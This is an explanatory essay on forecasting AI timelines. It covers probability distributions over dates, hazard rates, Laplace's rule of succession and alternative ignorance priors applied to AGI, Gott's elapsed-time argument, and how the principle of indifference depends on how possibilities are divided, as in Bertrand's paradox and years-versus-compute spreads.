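# Ignorance Priors and Mechanistic Models in Forecasting AI Timelines

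## What a timeline forecast is and what it needs

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Forecasts most often concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no higher cost. Governments, companies and people choosing a career now plan around guesses about when AGI will arrive, and those guesses differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that people with similar training, working in the same place and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

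Much of the variation between forecasts comes from the kind of reasoning each forecaster starts with. Some start from ignorance and spread probability evenly over what they do not know. Some extend a measured trend. Others model how computing power and research effort produce progress, and use the model to estimate a date.

### Reading a distribution over dates

A full timeline forecast is a probability distribution over dates, because a single year leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. It assigns a probability to each year in which the event might happen and to the possibility that it never does, and these add up to 100%. The "probability by year X" is the sum of the probabilities from now to the end of year X. The median is the year in which that running total passes 50%. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the years in which it passes 10% and 90%, and the range between them is the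 80% interval. The mode is the single most likely year, and it can be some way from the median.

Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At that time Kokotajlo's distribution peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance that this would have happened by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates, but the shape is typical. Ord objects that almost everyone would take "four years", the time to the median, to mean "between three and five years", even though Kokotajlo saw a one in ten chance of waiting more than 25 years.

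The same group had already run into this problem with the mode in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes a detailed scenario where superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction. The team later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later.

The long right-hand side of such a curve is its tail. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the 10th percentile for full automation of coding at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. The 90th percentile is therefore more than fifty years after the median, while the 10th is only five years before it. Those dates are also out of date, but this lopsidedness is common in the field because the event cannot happen earlier than now, while delays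 have no such limit. A long tail also makes the average date much later, so the median is usually the better summary.

### The hazard rate

Every share in a distribution is a probability as seen from today. For many purposes a more useful number is the hazard rate: the chance that the event happens this year, given that it has not happened yet. If T is the year of the event, then

hazard in year t = P(T = t) / P(T ≥ t)

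If the hazard is a constant 5% a year, the chance, seen from today, that the event falls in the tenth year is only about 3.2%, because nine years must first pass without it (0.95⁹ × 0.05). The cumulative probability is one minus the product of the yearly chances of *no* event. Over ten years that is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Adding the ten hazards would give 50%, which is too high because each later 5% applies only if the event has not already happened. The median falls in the fourteenth year.

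Real forecasts rarely have a constant hazard. Forethought's essay splits Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. There is a 72% chance of reaching the next term without the event, so the hazard rises from 28% in the current term to 35/72, or 49%, in the next. It then falls to 13/37, or 35%, in the third.

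The fall occurs because the wait is evidence of how hard the problem is. If expert-level AI has still not appeared by January 2033, the quick routes to it have probably failed, and most of the remaining probability belongs to the slow ones. The probability can therefore fall even though AI will presumably be more advanced in the mid-2030s than in the early 2030s.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

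Bayesian updating is a way to calculate how a piece of evidence should change a forecaster's probabilities. It needs a prior, which is the probability the forecaster gives each hypothesis before considering that evidence. It also needs a likelihood for each hypothesis, which is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. The forecaster multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives the posterior.

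A footnote by Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, supplies convenient numbers. Take two theories of how hard AGI is. On the "hard" theory there was a 50% chance that the world would reach the end of 2020 without AGI. On the "easy" theory the chance was 25%. Someone who began with equal faith in both, and then saw 2020 end without AGI, would calculate:

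- hard: 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25
- easy: 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125

The total is 0.375, so the probability of the hard theory is now 0.25/0.375, or two thirds, and that of the easy one is one third. If the chance of AGI in the following decade is 10% under the hard theory and 30% under the easy one, the combined forecast drops from 20% to just under 17%.

That is a modest change for more than six decades of evidence. The result also depends heavily on the starting point. Someone who began 90% confident in the easy theory would still be 82% confident after the same update. The evidence doubles the odds in favour of the hard theory in both cases, but it doesn't determine what those odds should have been in 1956.

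The terms "prior" and "posterior" are relative, since the posterior from one piece of evidence is the prior for the next. Davidson calls his report's output a prior but concedes that, strictly speaking, it is a posterior, because it accounts for the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020.

### Where the probabilities come from

The equal weights in that example were arbitrary. A real forecaster needs a source for the weights, and we can roughly order the main sources by how much knowledge of AI they require.

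The ignorance prior, at the low end, is meant to express no relevant knowledge. The forecaster uses little more than the number of years people have been trying and the fact that they have not succeeded. Davidson asks what someone who knows slightly more should believe. This person has been isolated since 1956 and has never seen an AI system do anything, but gets one update a year on the inputs to AI research, such as researcher-years and computation, and on whether AGI exists yet. Davidson acknowledges that this method excludes evidence on how close AGI is and how fast the field is approaching it, which some people consider the most important evidence. In 2021 Davidson thought the omission made near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems then were nowhere near AGI. That argument weakens as systems improve, and at some point the omission starts to make the probabilities too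 low.

Trend extrapolation requires a measured series, a reason to expect its pattern to continue, and a threshold that stands for the event. One widely used series is the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In the simplest version of the method, the forecaster extends METR's curve, picks a horizon to represent full automation of coding, and reads off the date when the curve reaches it. METR's curve is based on data, but the threshold is a guess, as the AI Futures Project admits.

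Mechanistic models, at the far end, derive dates from the inputs that cause progress and a rule linking those inputs to abilities. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* points out two possibilities that a straight extension of the METR curve ignores. Growth in chips, investment and staff may slow, which would bend the curve down, and AI may speed up AI research, which would bend it up. A mechanistic model can represent both, but it helps only to the extent that the forecaster knows how the mechanism works. It also needs many more numbers, and by the group's own account only some of them have a basis in data, while "the rest are intuitive guesses".

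The boundaries between these approaches are not sharp. The AI Futures model still relied on the METR trend at that stage, and Lifland adjusted its median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Expert surveys and prediction markets, which Sarma and colleagues review alongside the modelling work, have no fixed place on the line because they collect opinions that people may have reached by any of these approaches or by none.

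### Which event the date refers to

Anyone comparing two timeline forecasts should first check that they are for the same event, because often they are not. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events that people may have in mind when they talk about timelines, including the first system with a particular ability, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone.

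| Milestone | The event | Definition in |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | AI can do all the coding at a company building AGI, replacing its entire coding staff | *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI can do all of the company's AI research, making its human researchers obsolete | *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* |
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person | Sarma and colleagues |
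| AGI | Software can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no higher cost | Davidson |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI equals or beats the best human specialists at nearly every cognitive task | *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Sarma and colleagues |

The first two milestones concern work inside an AI company. Software that reached them might still be unable to do every other office job, though many forecasters expect that ability to follow quickly. The last milestone concerns the world outside, and could come long after the ability exists. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a system has the ability, people use it in products and workplaces, and the effects show up in measures such as productivity and employment. When American factories switched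 to electricity, productivity gains lagged the first adoption by two to four decades. AI may well spread faster, given that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Even forecasts that share a label may not be about the same milestone. Sarma and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence in one place as in the table, and in another as machines that outperform humans at every task, which is a much higher bar. Ord's "transformative AI" is a system that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, which is far short of a second industrial revolution. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the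 full automation of labour.

Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that estimates the probability of success using only a count of past failures, gives about a 12% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, as seen from the end of 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect fully automated AI research in 2027. These forecasts concern different events, and they are also different kinds of statement. The first is a probability for a fixed date, while the second is a date the group thinks likely, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Someone who expected governments to slow it could give a later date without disagreeing with the group about the technology.

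But the choice of event cannot explain the whole gap. The same group sees a serious chance, well above 12%, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, again assuming no slowdown. Such a system would be AGI or very close to it, ignoring the cost of running it. Anyone who accepts that forecast and expects no slowdown cannot also accept a 12% chance of AGI by 2036.

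## Forecasting from ignorance with Laplace's rule

The 12% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 comes from a rule based on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when no evidence favours any of them. Someone who knows only that a coin is under one of three cups gives each cup a probability of one third. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied the principle to an unknown chance. In his example, someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far estimates how likely it is to rise tomorrow. Davidson remarks that three sunrises in a row hardly justify certainty about a fourth, so the estimate should not simply be the share of past days with a sunrise, which is 100%. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same chance of rising each day, that this chance is unknown, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely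 before any sunrises are observed.

### Deriving the rule of succession

For AGI, each year of effort is a trial, and a success is a year in which someone builds it. Call the unknown yearly chance p. The prior is uniform, so no value of p starts with an advantage. If the chance is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Multiplying the prior by this likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior density

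(n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

which leans further towards small values of p with every failure. The probability that the next trial succeeds is the average of p under this posterior:

P(success on the next trial) = ∫₀¹ p (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

This is the rule of succession. To look further ahead, the forecaster averages (1 − p)ᵐ, the chance of m more failures, over the same posterior:

P(no success in the next m trials) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

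Multiplying the yearly chances of failure, (n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) and so on, gives the same result, because everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator.

*Laplace's Rule of Succession*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, derives the rule without calculus. Someone rolls a billiard ball along a table and marks where it stops, then rolls more balls and notes whether each stops to the left or right of the mark. The position of the mark represents p. If n balls have all stopped on the right, the balls and the mark leave n + 2 gaps, and the next ball is equally likely to stop in any of them. Only one gap is to the left of the mark, so the chance of a first "left" is 1/(n + 2). Zabell (1989), a history of the debate over the rule, begins with a version that needs only finite collections, arguing that the infinite element in the usual derivation is unnecessary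 and can mislead.

Another way to remember the rule is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real trials, then take the share of successes.

Laplace put the recorded history of sunrises at 5,000 years, which gave odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. But he commented that the number is far greater for someone who knows what makes the sun rise (quoted in Wikipedia's article *Rule of succession*).

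### The rule applied to AGI

Davidson starts the count in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, the usual birth date of AI as a field. By the end of 2020 that made 64 failures. The chance of AGI in 2021 was therefore 1/66, or 1.5%. The chance of getting through the 16 years to the end of 2036 without it was 65/81, or 80%, which leaves 20% for AGI. (The product printed in Davidson's report runs one factor too far, to 81/82, though the answer still comes to about a fifth.)

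At the end of 2026 there are 70 failures, and ten years remain until the same deadline. The chance of no AGI is now 71/81, so the chance of AGI is 12%. The median wait is n + 1 = 71 years, which puts the median date at 2097. The cumulative probability passes 10% in 2034 and does not reach 90% until about 2665. The distribution's tail is so long that the average wait is infinite.

Most of the fall from 20% to 12% comes from the deadline being closer, rather than from the six additional years of failure. With the count left at 64 failures, the rule would give 13% for a ten-year period. The additional failures have a larger effect on the median date, which was 2085 at the end of 2020 and moves back two years for every year without AGI. These adjustments would have been the same whatever AI systems had learned to do between 2021 and 2026, because the number of failures is the only input that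 changed.

### Other priors for the same ignorance

A uniform prior over p is only one way to express ignorance about it. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, a discussion on LessWrong, raises the complaint that this prior privileges one description of chance. A prior that is uniform over chances from 0 to 1 is not uniform over odds, because it puts half the probability on odds between 0 and 1 and the other half on all odds above 1. The statistician Harold Jeffreys designed the Jeffreys prior to avoid this problem. It puts more weight on values of p close to 0 and 1, and is equivalent to having seen half a success and half a failure, so real failures outweigh it sooner than they outweigh the uniform prior. After n failures, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(2n + 2).

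The Haldane prior, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, has no imaginary trials, so the estimate is the share of successes so far, which for AGI is zero. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) points out that, strictly speaking, there is no estimate without any successes, because the posterior cannot be rescaled to add up to 100%.

The Jeffreys prior gives a 6% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, half of Laplace's figure, and the Haldane prior gives no usable estimate, although all three are meant to express the same lack of knowledge.

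The choice of prior would hardly matter if there were enough successes on record. For example, Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance that Chile reaches 2030 without another earthquake of magnitude 8 or more. With only the last three such earthquakes as data, Laplace's rule gives 24%, while a prior closely related to the Haldane prior gives 38%. With the last fourteen, which go back to 1906, they give 40% and 44%. AGI has no successes to count, so the choice of prior still affects the forecast substantially.

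### Forecasting from elapsed time alone

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at nearly the same numbers as Laplace with no trials and no unknown chance. Assuming only that the reader is a random intelligent observer, Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, put the total lifespan of the human species between 0.2 and 8 million years, at 95% confidence. The argument is that someone who comes across a thing at a random moment has a 50% chance of finding it in the first half of its life, a 10% chance of finding it in the first tenth, and so on. It follows that

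P(the thing lasts at least Y times its present age again) = 1/(1 + Y)

and that its future will, with 95% probability, be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Here the thing that lasts is the period of trying to build AGI without success, which is 70 years old. The chance that it goes on for ten more years is 1/(1 + 10/70), or 87.5%, leaving 12.5% for AGI. The 95% range for its end runs from late 2028 to beyond the year 4700.

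Sevilla and Erdil derive the same formula from Laplace's rule. They make the trials shorter and shorter, because the rule's forecasts depend somewhat on trial length, a problem discussed in the next section. As the trials shrink, the probability of another t years without a success, after T years without one, approaches 1/(1 + t/T).

*Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) uses a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that the total wait exceeds x years is (x₀/x)^α, where x₀ is the time already spent. With α = 1, this is again the continuous version of Laplace's rule. The paper also cites support for the distribution from dimensional analysis and from the mathematics of stable distributions, which keep their shape when independent copies are added together. Davidson takes from the paper an argument against using a bell curve. A bell curve's tail falls so fast that, once the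 expected date has passed, each further year of failure makes success in the next year more likely, which is an unreasonable conclusion to draw after 500 years of failure.

Fallenstein and Mennen's curve forecasts when people will be able to tell how much further progress AGI needs, not when AGI will arrive. *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes their comparison of AGI to an aircraft, in which the curve is for the start of "taxiing to the runway" rather than take-off. Forecasting this earlier event avoids giving AGI too high a chance of arriving next year while it is plainly far off, but the curve is no longer useful once the event has happened. The AI Futures Project, which expects fully automated AI research in 2027, evidently thinks it already has.

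| Starting point | AGI in 2027 | AGI by the end of 2036 | Median wait from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior (Laplace's rule) | 1.4% | 12.3% | 71 years |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.7% | 6.4% | about 210 years |
| Haldane prior | no usable figure | no usable figure | no usable figure |
| Elapsed time alone (Pareto with α = 1) | 1.4% | 12.5% | 70 years |

The top and bottom rows share a prior, so their agreement is not confirmation. In *Predicting future duration from present age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2008) showed that for Gott's formula to hold, someone who doesn't yet know a thing's age must have a prior for its total duration T proportional to 1/T². Before any failures, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/(n(n + 1)) to a first success in year n, which is almost the same curve. Sevilla and Erdil offer another derivation, based on a formal theory of induction that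 favours simple programs, which also starts with a prior of roughly 1/k² for a run of k failures.

Caves also thinks Gott's own derivation fails. About half the dogs in a random group will be in the first half of their lives, but he argues that you can't apply that proportion to a particular dog once you know its age. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by members of a university physics department and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that were over ten years old. Caves would win if the dog died before doubling its age, and he gave Gott odds of two to one. Gott refused. All six dogs had died by 2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

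Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, replies that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition and that a fair test uses the whole sample. The formula does well on such a test. Of the 313 world leaders in power on the day the 1993 paper appeared, the 95% range was right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one case undecided. Caves accepts such results, since the formula has to work across a sample chosen without regard to age. But a forecast of AGI concerns a single case of known age, as with the oldest dogs. Most people also don't ask about AGI at a random moment. Many ask because AI has been advancing quickly.

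### The first-year problem

Gott would not use the formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. A forecast made in 1956, when AGI research began, has the same problem. With n set to zero, Laplace's rule implies that the field's founders should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of effort, by the end of 1957. The multi-year formula gives 91% within ten years. The Jeffreys prior also starts at 50% and reaches 82% within ten years.

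Davidson attributes this to how much the prior leaves out. It is symmetric between "someone builds AGI this year" and "nobody builds AGI this year", so it excludes even the common knowledge that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

Seventy years of failure have not corrected the mistake. After n years of failure, Laplace's rule gives a yearly chance of 1/(2 + n). Suppose a second forecaster in 1956 gave the first year a chance of 1 in 100, by assuming one imaginary success and 99 imaginary failures. This forecaster's yearly chance is 1/(100 + n). Every real failure adds one to both denominators, so after 70 failures they are 72 and 170. The difference stays at 98, which becomes unimportant only when n is much larger than 100. Until then Laplace's forecaster remains too optimistic, here by more than a factor of two. The cautious forecaster gives AGI by 2036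 a chance of just under 6%. The failures are evidence against AGI being easy, but they don't replace the doubts that a sensible person would have had before the first one. A later section covers Davidson's semi-informative prior, which addresses how to choose the first-year chance.

The rule also fits 1956 badly because it gives no probability to AGI never arriving, since the chance of m more failures shrinks to zero as m grows. Besides the prior named after him, Haldane proposed a rule of succession that allows for "never". *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* gives its probability of one more failure after n failures as (n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 3)/(n + 2). This corresponds to giving "never" half of the prior probability. After 70 failures, it puts the chance of AGI next year at 1 in 5,184, compared with 1 in 72 under Laplace's rule.

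Most people would find a 50% probability that AGI is impossible far too high, but a much smaller one also has a large effect. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 10% probability to AGI being impossible and otherwise followed Laplace's rule. By the end of 2026, after seventy years without AGI, the 10% would have grown to 89%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 1.4%. The increase is so large because Laplace's rule gave those seventy years without AGI only a 1 in 71 chance. Almost any rival hypothesis would have given that outcome a higher probability, so the 89% is no reason to think that AGI is impossible.

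The rule is nearly right when the observed duration outweighs everything the forecaster knew beforehand. After 10,000 years of failed attempts, the two forecasters above would put the next year's chance at 1/10,002 and 1/10,100, a negligible difference. Sevilla and Erdil call their version safe under this condition and warn against using it when the period observed is much shorter than the period ahead. Caves would restrict Gott's formula to cases with no identifiable time scale. Human life has an obvious one, so it is a mistake to use the formula to give a 60-year-old a 50% chance of reaching 120.

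Knowledge of time scales can also point towards a shorter wait. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs baseball team had gone about a century without winning the World Series, and Gott's formula gave a 50% chance of at least another 99 years without a title. Caves noted that players, managers and owners all turn over much faster than that, and that if each of the 30 clubs had an equal chance every year, the probability of another 99 years without a title would be 3.5%. The Cubs next won the World Series in 2016, eight years later.

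The usual slowness of ambitious research suggests that 12% is too high for AGI, while the abilities of current AI systems may show that it is too low. Laplace's rule takes neither into account. Caves's general view that "readily available current information is more cogent than prior information" would favour the evidence from current systems.

### The constant-chance objection

Many people reject an earlier step, the derivation's assumption that each year has the same chance of producing AGI, because technologies build on earlier work. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, however lucky they were, and a year of research with modern computers is a different sort of attempt from a year with 1950s machines. The rule also lowers the estimated yearly chance after every failure, even if the failures are bringing success closer.

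Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic and offers three replies. One is to start the count later, say in 1966, after a decade in which success was impossible. Under Laplace's rule, this raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 12% to 14%, but it gives AGI an even chance of arriving in 1967, which is also absurd. Davidson admits that the true probability would have risen gradually.

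The next reply is to model the steps, as Davidson did by building versions in which AGI requires several achievements, sometimes one after another. The yearly chance of AGI then starts very low, climbs for some decades and slowly declines. With comparable inputs, the results of these versions come within a factor of two of the simple model's after 20 to 50 years of effort, because a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps are left must allow that only one may remain.

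That agreement depends on the forecaster not knowing what remains to be done. Suppose the forecaster knew at the end of 2020 how many independent achievements were still missing, and that people had been attempting each of them since 1956. Applying Laplace's rule to each one gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if one is missing, 4% if two are, and 0.8% if three are. Davidson considers independence an aggressive assumption, since it implies that the last three steps would look just as hard even if researchers had already completed 997 others. Still, fairly modest knowledge of what remains can change the forecast by far more than a factor of two.

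Davidson's last reply is that the framework need not be literally true. The forecaster can ignore the trials and treat the resulting curve as a direct statement of how much effort AGI might take. The forecast then depends on how high the curve starts and how quickly it falls. Davidson expects any other reasonable curve with similar inputs to give an answer within a factor of two, but concedes that the argument is not conclusive.

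This works better as a defence of Davidson's framework, where the forecaster chooses the starting height, than of Laplace's rule. The principle of indifference entered the derivation only through the uniform prior over p. Davidson acknowledges that without p, nothing motivates this particular family of curves, so a forecaster who wants to keep Laplace's rule needs another reason for it. The obvious candidate is scale invariance, which says that the chance of success in the next 20 years after 20 years of failure should equal the chance in the next 30 years after 30 years of failure. Davidson finds this reasonable once the effort has gone on for much longer than anyone first expected. But it brings back the first-year problem near the start, because a single year of failure would leave a 50% chance of success in the second.

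## Why indifference depends on how the possibilities are divided

Laplace's rule assumes a uniform prior over the chance of AGI per year. A forecaster who knew just as little but counted in months, or in units of compute, would put the uniform prior on a different quantity and get different dates. Every use of the principle of indifference has this problem, and philosophers have argued about it since the nineteenth century.

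The economist John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle of indifference, imagined a man whose home country is France, Ireland or Great Britain. With no evidence favoring any of the three, the principle gives France a probability of 1/3. But if the possibilities are divided into France and the British Isles, France gets 1/2. Norton (2008) treats this as the typical case in *Ignorance and Indifference*. A partition divides what might happen into exclusive possibilities that together cover everything. Partition dependence means that equal probabilities over one partition conflict with equal probabilities over another.

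When the possibilities are countries, one could insist on the longest list available. Lengths, dates and amounts of compute are continuous, so they have no longest list, and the forecaster has to choose which quantity to spread the probability over.

### The cube factory and the random chord

The best-known modern example comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*, which Reiff (2025) quotes in *The Cube Factory Paradox*. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. What is the probability that one of its cubes has an edge of at most 1 cm?

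Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* gives two answers for the probability that a cube's edge is shorter than 1 cm. Edges run from 0 to 2 cm, so spreading probability evenly over edge length gives 1/2. Volumes run from 0 to 8 cm³, and a cube with a 1 cm edge has a volume of 1 cm³, so spreading probability evenly over volume gives 1/8. The University of Leeds' *Justified belief and possible worlds* also considers face area. For these cubes it runs from 0 to 4 cm², which gives 1/4. All three answers concern the same cubes and start from the same information.

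Van Fraassen's case derives from a problem that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1888. Bertrand considered an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and asked for the probability that a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) drawn at random is longer than a side of the triangle.

- Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and choose its direction evenly. The chord is longer if it falls inside the triangle's 60° angle, out of the 180° available, so the answer is 1/3.
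- Fix the direction of the chord and choose its distance from the centre evenly. It is longer if it crosses the inner half of the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint evenly over the area of the circle. The chord is longer if the midpoint falls within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

Bertrand concluded that none of the three answers is false, none is exact, and the question is badly posed. He attributed this to the infinite number of chords. According to *The Well-Posed Problem* (Jaynes, 1973), almost all later writers on probability went further and rejected the principle of indifference altogether.

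### Grain: the length of a trial

Partition dependence takes two forms in AGI forecasting. The form that is easy to remove is dependence on grain, the size of the pieces into which a forecaster divides a given quantity.

Davidson shows that, at the start of the effort, Laplace's rule gives different forecasts for different trial lengths, even though nothing about AI differs between them. The rule gives a 91% chance of AGI in the first ten years of effort with one-year trials, 83% with two-year trials, and 99% with one-month trials.

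The cause is the same as with the cubes. If the monthly chance is p, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − p)¹², so a monthly chance of only 5.6% means a yearly chance of 50%. Someone who spreads probability evenly over the monthly chance is therefore 94% sure that the yearly chance is above 50%. The Jeffreys prior doesn't solve this problem, since the probability of success it gives for the first ten years also depends on the length of a trial. That probability is 75% with two-year trials, 82% with one-year trials and 95% with one-month trials.

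Davidson's remedy is to fix the chance of success over a stretch of time first, and to choose the length of a trial afterwards. Suppose the forecaster decides that the first 20 years of effort had a 10% chance of producing AGI. The first-trial probability, meaning the probability that the very first trial succeeds, then has to shrink along with the trials:

| Length of a trial | First ten years under Laplace's rule | First-trial probability that gives 10% in 20 years | First ten years with that probability |
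|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 83% | 1/91 | 5.3% |
| One year | 91% | 1/181 | 5.3% |
| One month | 99% | 1/2,161 | 5.3% |

After seventy years of failure to build AGI, the length of a trial hardly changes the forecast, even without the remedy. Laplace's rule gives a 12.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 with two-year trials, 12.3% with one-year trials and 12.5% with one-month trials. The drawback of the remedy is that the forecaster can't derive the 10% from indifference and must get it from somewhere else.

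### Choice of variable: years or compute

Davidson calls a change of grain, such as from years to months, trivial because it leaves the ratio of trials between any two periods unchanged. The 2030s and the 2040s have the same number of trials whether a trial is a year or a month. If a trial is a tenfold increase in compute, the numbers may differ, because compute may grow much faster in one decade than in the other. Fixing a rate doesn't remove this other form of partition dependence, since the forecaster still has to say whether the rate is per year or per tenfold increase.

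A lot can depend on how the possibilities are divided, as in this made-up example. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive between the start of 2027 and the end of 2056, and knows nothing else about the date. Suppose also that the compute used to train the largest AI system grows fivefold a year from the start of 2027 to the end of 2032, and 1.3-fold a year after that.

Spread evenly over the thirty years, the probability that AGI arrives by the end of 2036 is 10/30, or 33%.

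The forecaster could instead spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of compute, so that every tenfold increase gets the same share. By the end of 2036, compute has grown by a factor of 5⁶ × 1.3⁴, or about 45,000, which is 4.65 orders of magnitude. By the end of 2056, it has grown by a factor of 5⁶ × 1.3²⁴, or about 8.5 million, which is 6.93 orders of magnitude. The chance by the end of 2036 is therefore 4.65/6.93, or 67%.

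The forecaster could also spread probability evenly over compute itself, so that every additional FLOP gets the same share. The chance is then about 45,000 divided by 8.5 million, or 0.5%.

| Even spread over | AGI by the end of 2036 | Median date | Share for 2027 | Share for 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 33% | end of 2041 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Logarithm of compute | 67% | late 2031 | 10% | 1.6% |
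| Compute | 0.5% | 2054 | 1 in 2 million | 23% |

Using smaller units does not change these results. Months give 33%, as years do, and doublings of compute give 67%, as tenfold increases do. All three spreads also give a 100% chance over the full thirty years, so they do not differ in the overall rate.

The gap between 33% and 67% comes entirely from the slowdown after 2032. If compute grew by the same factor every year, each year would contain the same share of an order of magnitude, and the two spreads would be the same. There are also more than three candidates. An even spread over the square root of compute gives 7%, one over its tenth root gives 49%, and other powers can give any answer between 0.5% and 67%.

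Real forecasts show milder versions of this. Davidson's central figures differ by a factor of nearly four depending on the definition of a trial, as a later section explains, and experts' estimates shift with how a question divides the answers.

### The argument against indifference

Shackel, in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, reconstructs Bertrand's reasoning in nine steps. The cube factory allows a shorter version:

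1. If someone has no evidence that favours any of several possibilities, each should get the same probability.
2. Someone who knows only that edges are at most 2 cm long has no evidence that favours "0 to 1 cm" over "1 to 2 cm".
3. The same person has no evidence that favours any of the eight volume bands "0 to 1 cm³", "1 to 2 cm³" and so on.
4. "The edge is at most 1 cm" and "the volume is at most 1 cm³" describe the same event.
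5. A rational person's degree of belief in an event is a single probability.

Applying indifference to edge length gives the event a probability of 1/2, and applying it to volume gives 1/8, so at least one premise is false. Nobody disputes that the two descriptions refer to the same event. Opponents of indifference reject the first premise, and its defenders have to restrict that premise or reject one of the others.

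One defence of the principle is that Bertrand's question is really several. Louis Marinoff argued in 1994 that Bertrand never said how to draw the chord, and that each way of drawing it has its own consistent answer. Marinoff distinguished seven such questions and allowed that there may be infinitely many. Van Fraassen had already objected, in a passage that Shackel quotes, that anyone who knows which quantity to spread the probability over no longer needs the principle, because its whole purpose was to turn an incompletely described problem into a definite one. Learning that spreading probability evenly over years and spreading it evenly over compute answer different questions does not help a forecaster who asks when AGI will arrive.

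### Indifference between problems

Jaynes, a physicist, thought that Bertrand's question did have a single answer. He argued that people should apply the principle of indifference to problems rather than events, because intuition is a poor guide to which events are equally possible. Problems that are the same in every stated respect should be assigned the same probabilities, and this requirement can be enough to determine the answer.

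Bertrand didn't specify the size of the circle or its position, so the answer can't depend on either. Jaynes imagines someone tossing long straws at a circle on the floor, and looks for a distribution of chords that would be the same for every circle. Take circles of different sizes with the same centre. The requirement then leaves only distributions in which the probability that a chord's midpoint lies within a distance r of the centre is

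(r/R)^q

where R is the radius of the circle and q is some positive number. That rules out the answer of 1/3. The answers 1/2 and 1/4 survive, with q = 1 and q = 2. Shifting the circle slightly to one side then forces q to be 1, so the probability of a long chord is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tried it by tossing broom straws at a five-inch circle, and the lengths of 128 chords matched the prediction closely.

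Jaynes's result may not answer Bertrand's question. Shackel objects that tossing straws is only one way to select a chord. It ties the chords of one circle to those of its neighbours, which the original question doesn't do. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) goes further and argues that Jaynes's method can produce every answer that indifference can, because the same symmetry can take different mathematical forms depending on how one selects the chord. The paper also describes an experiment that supports a different answer from Jaynes's.

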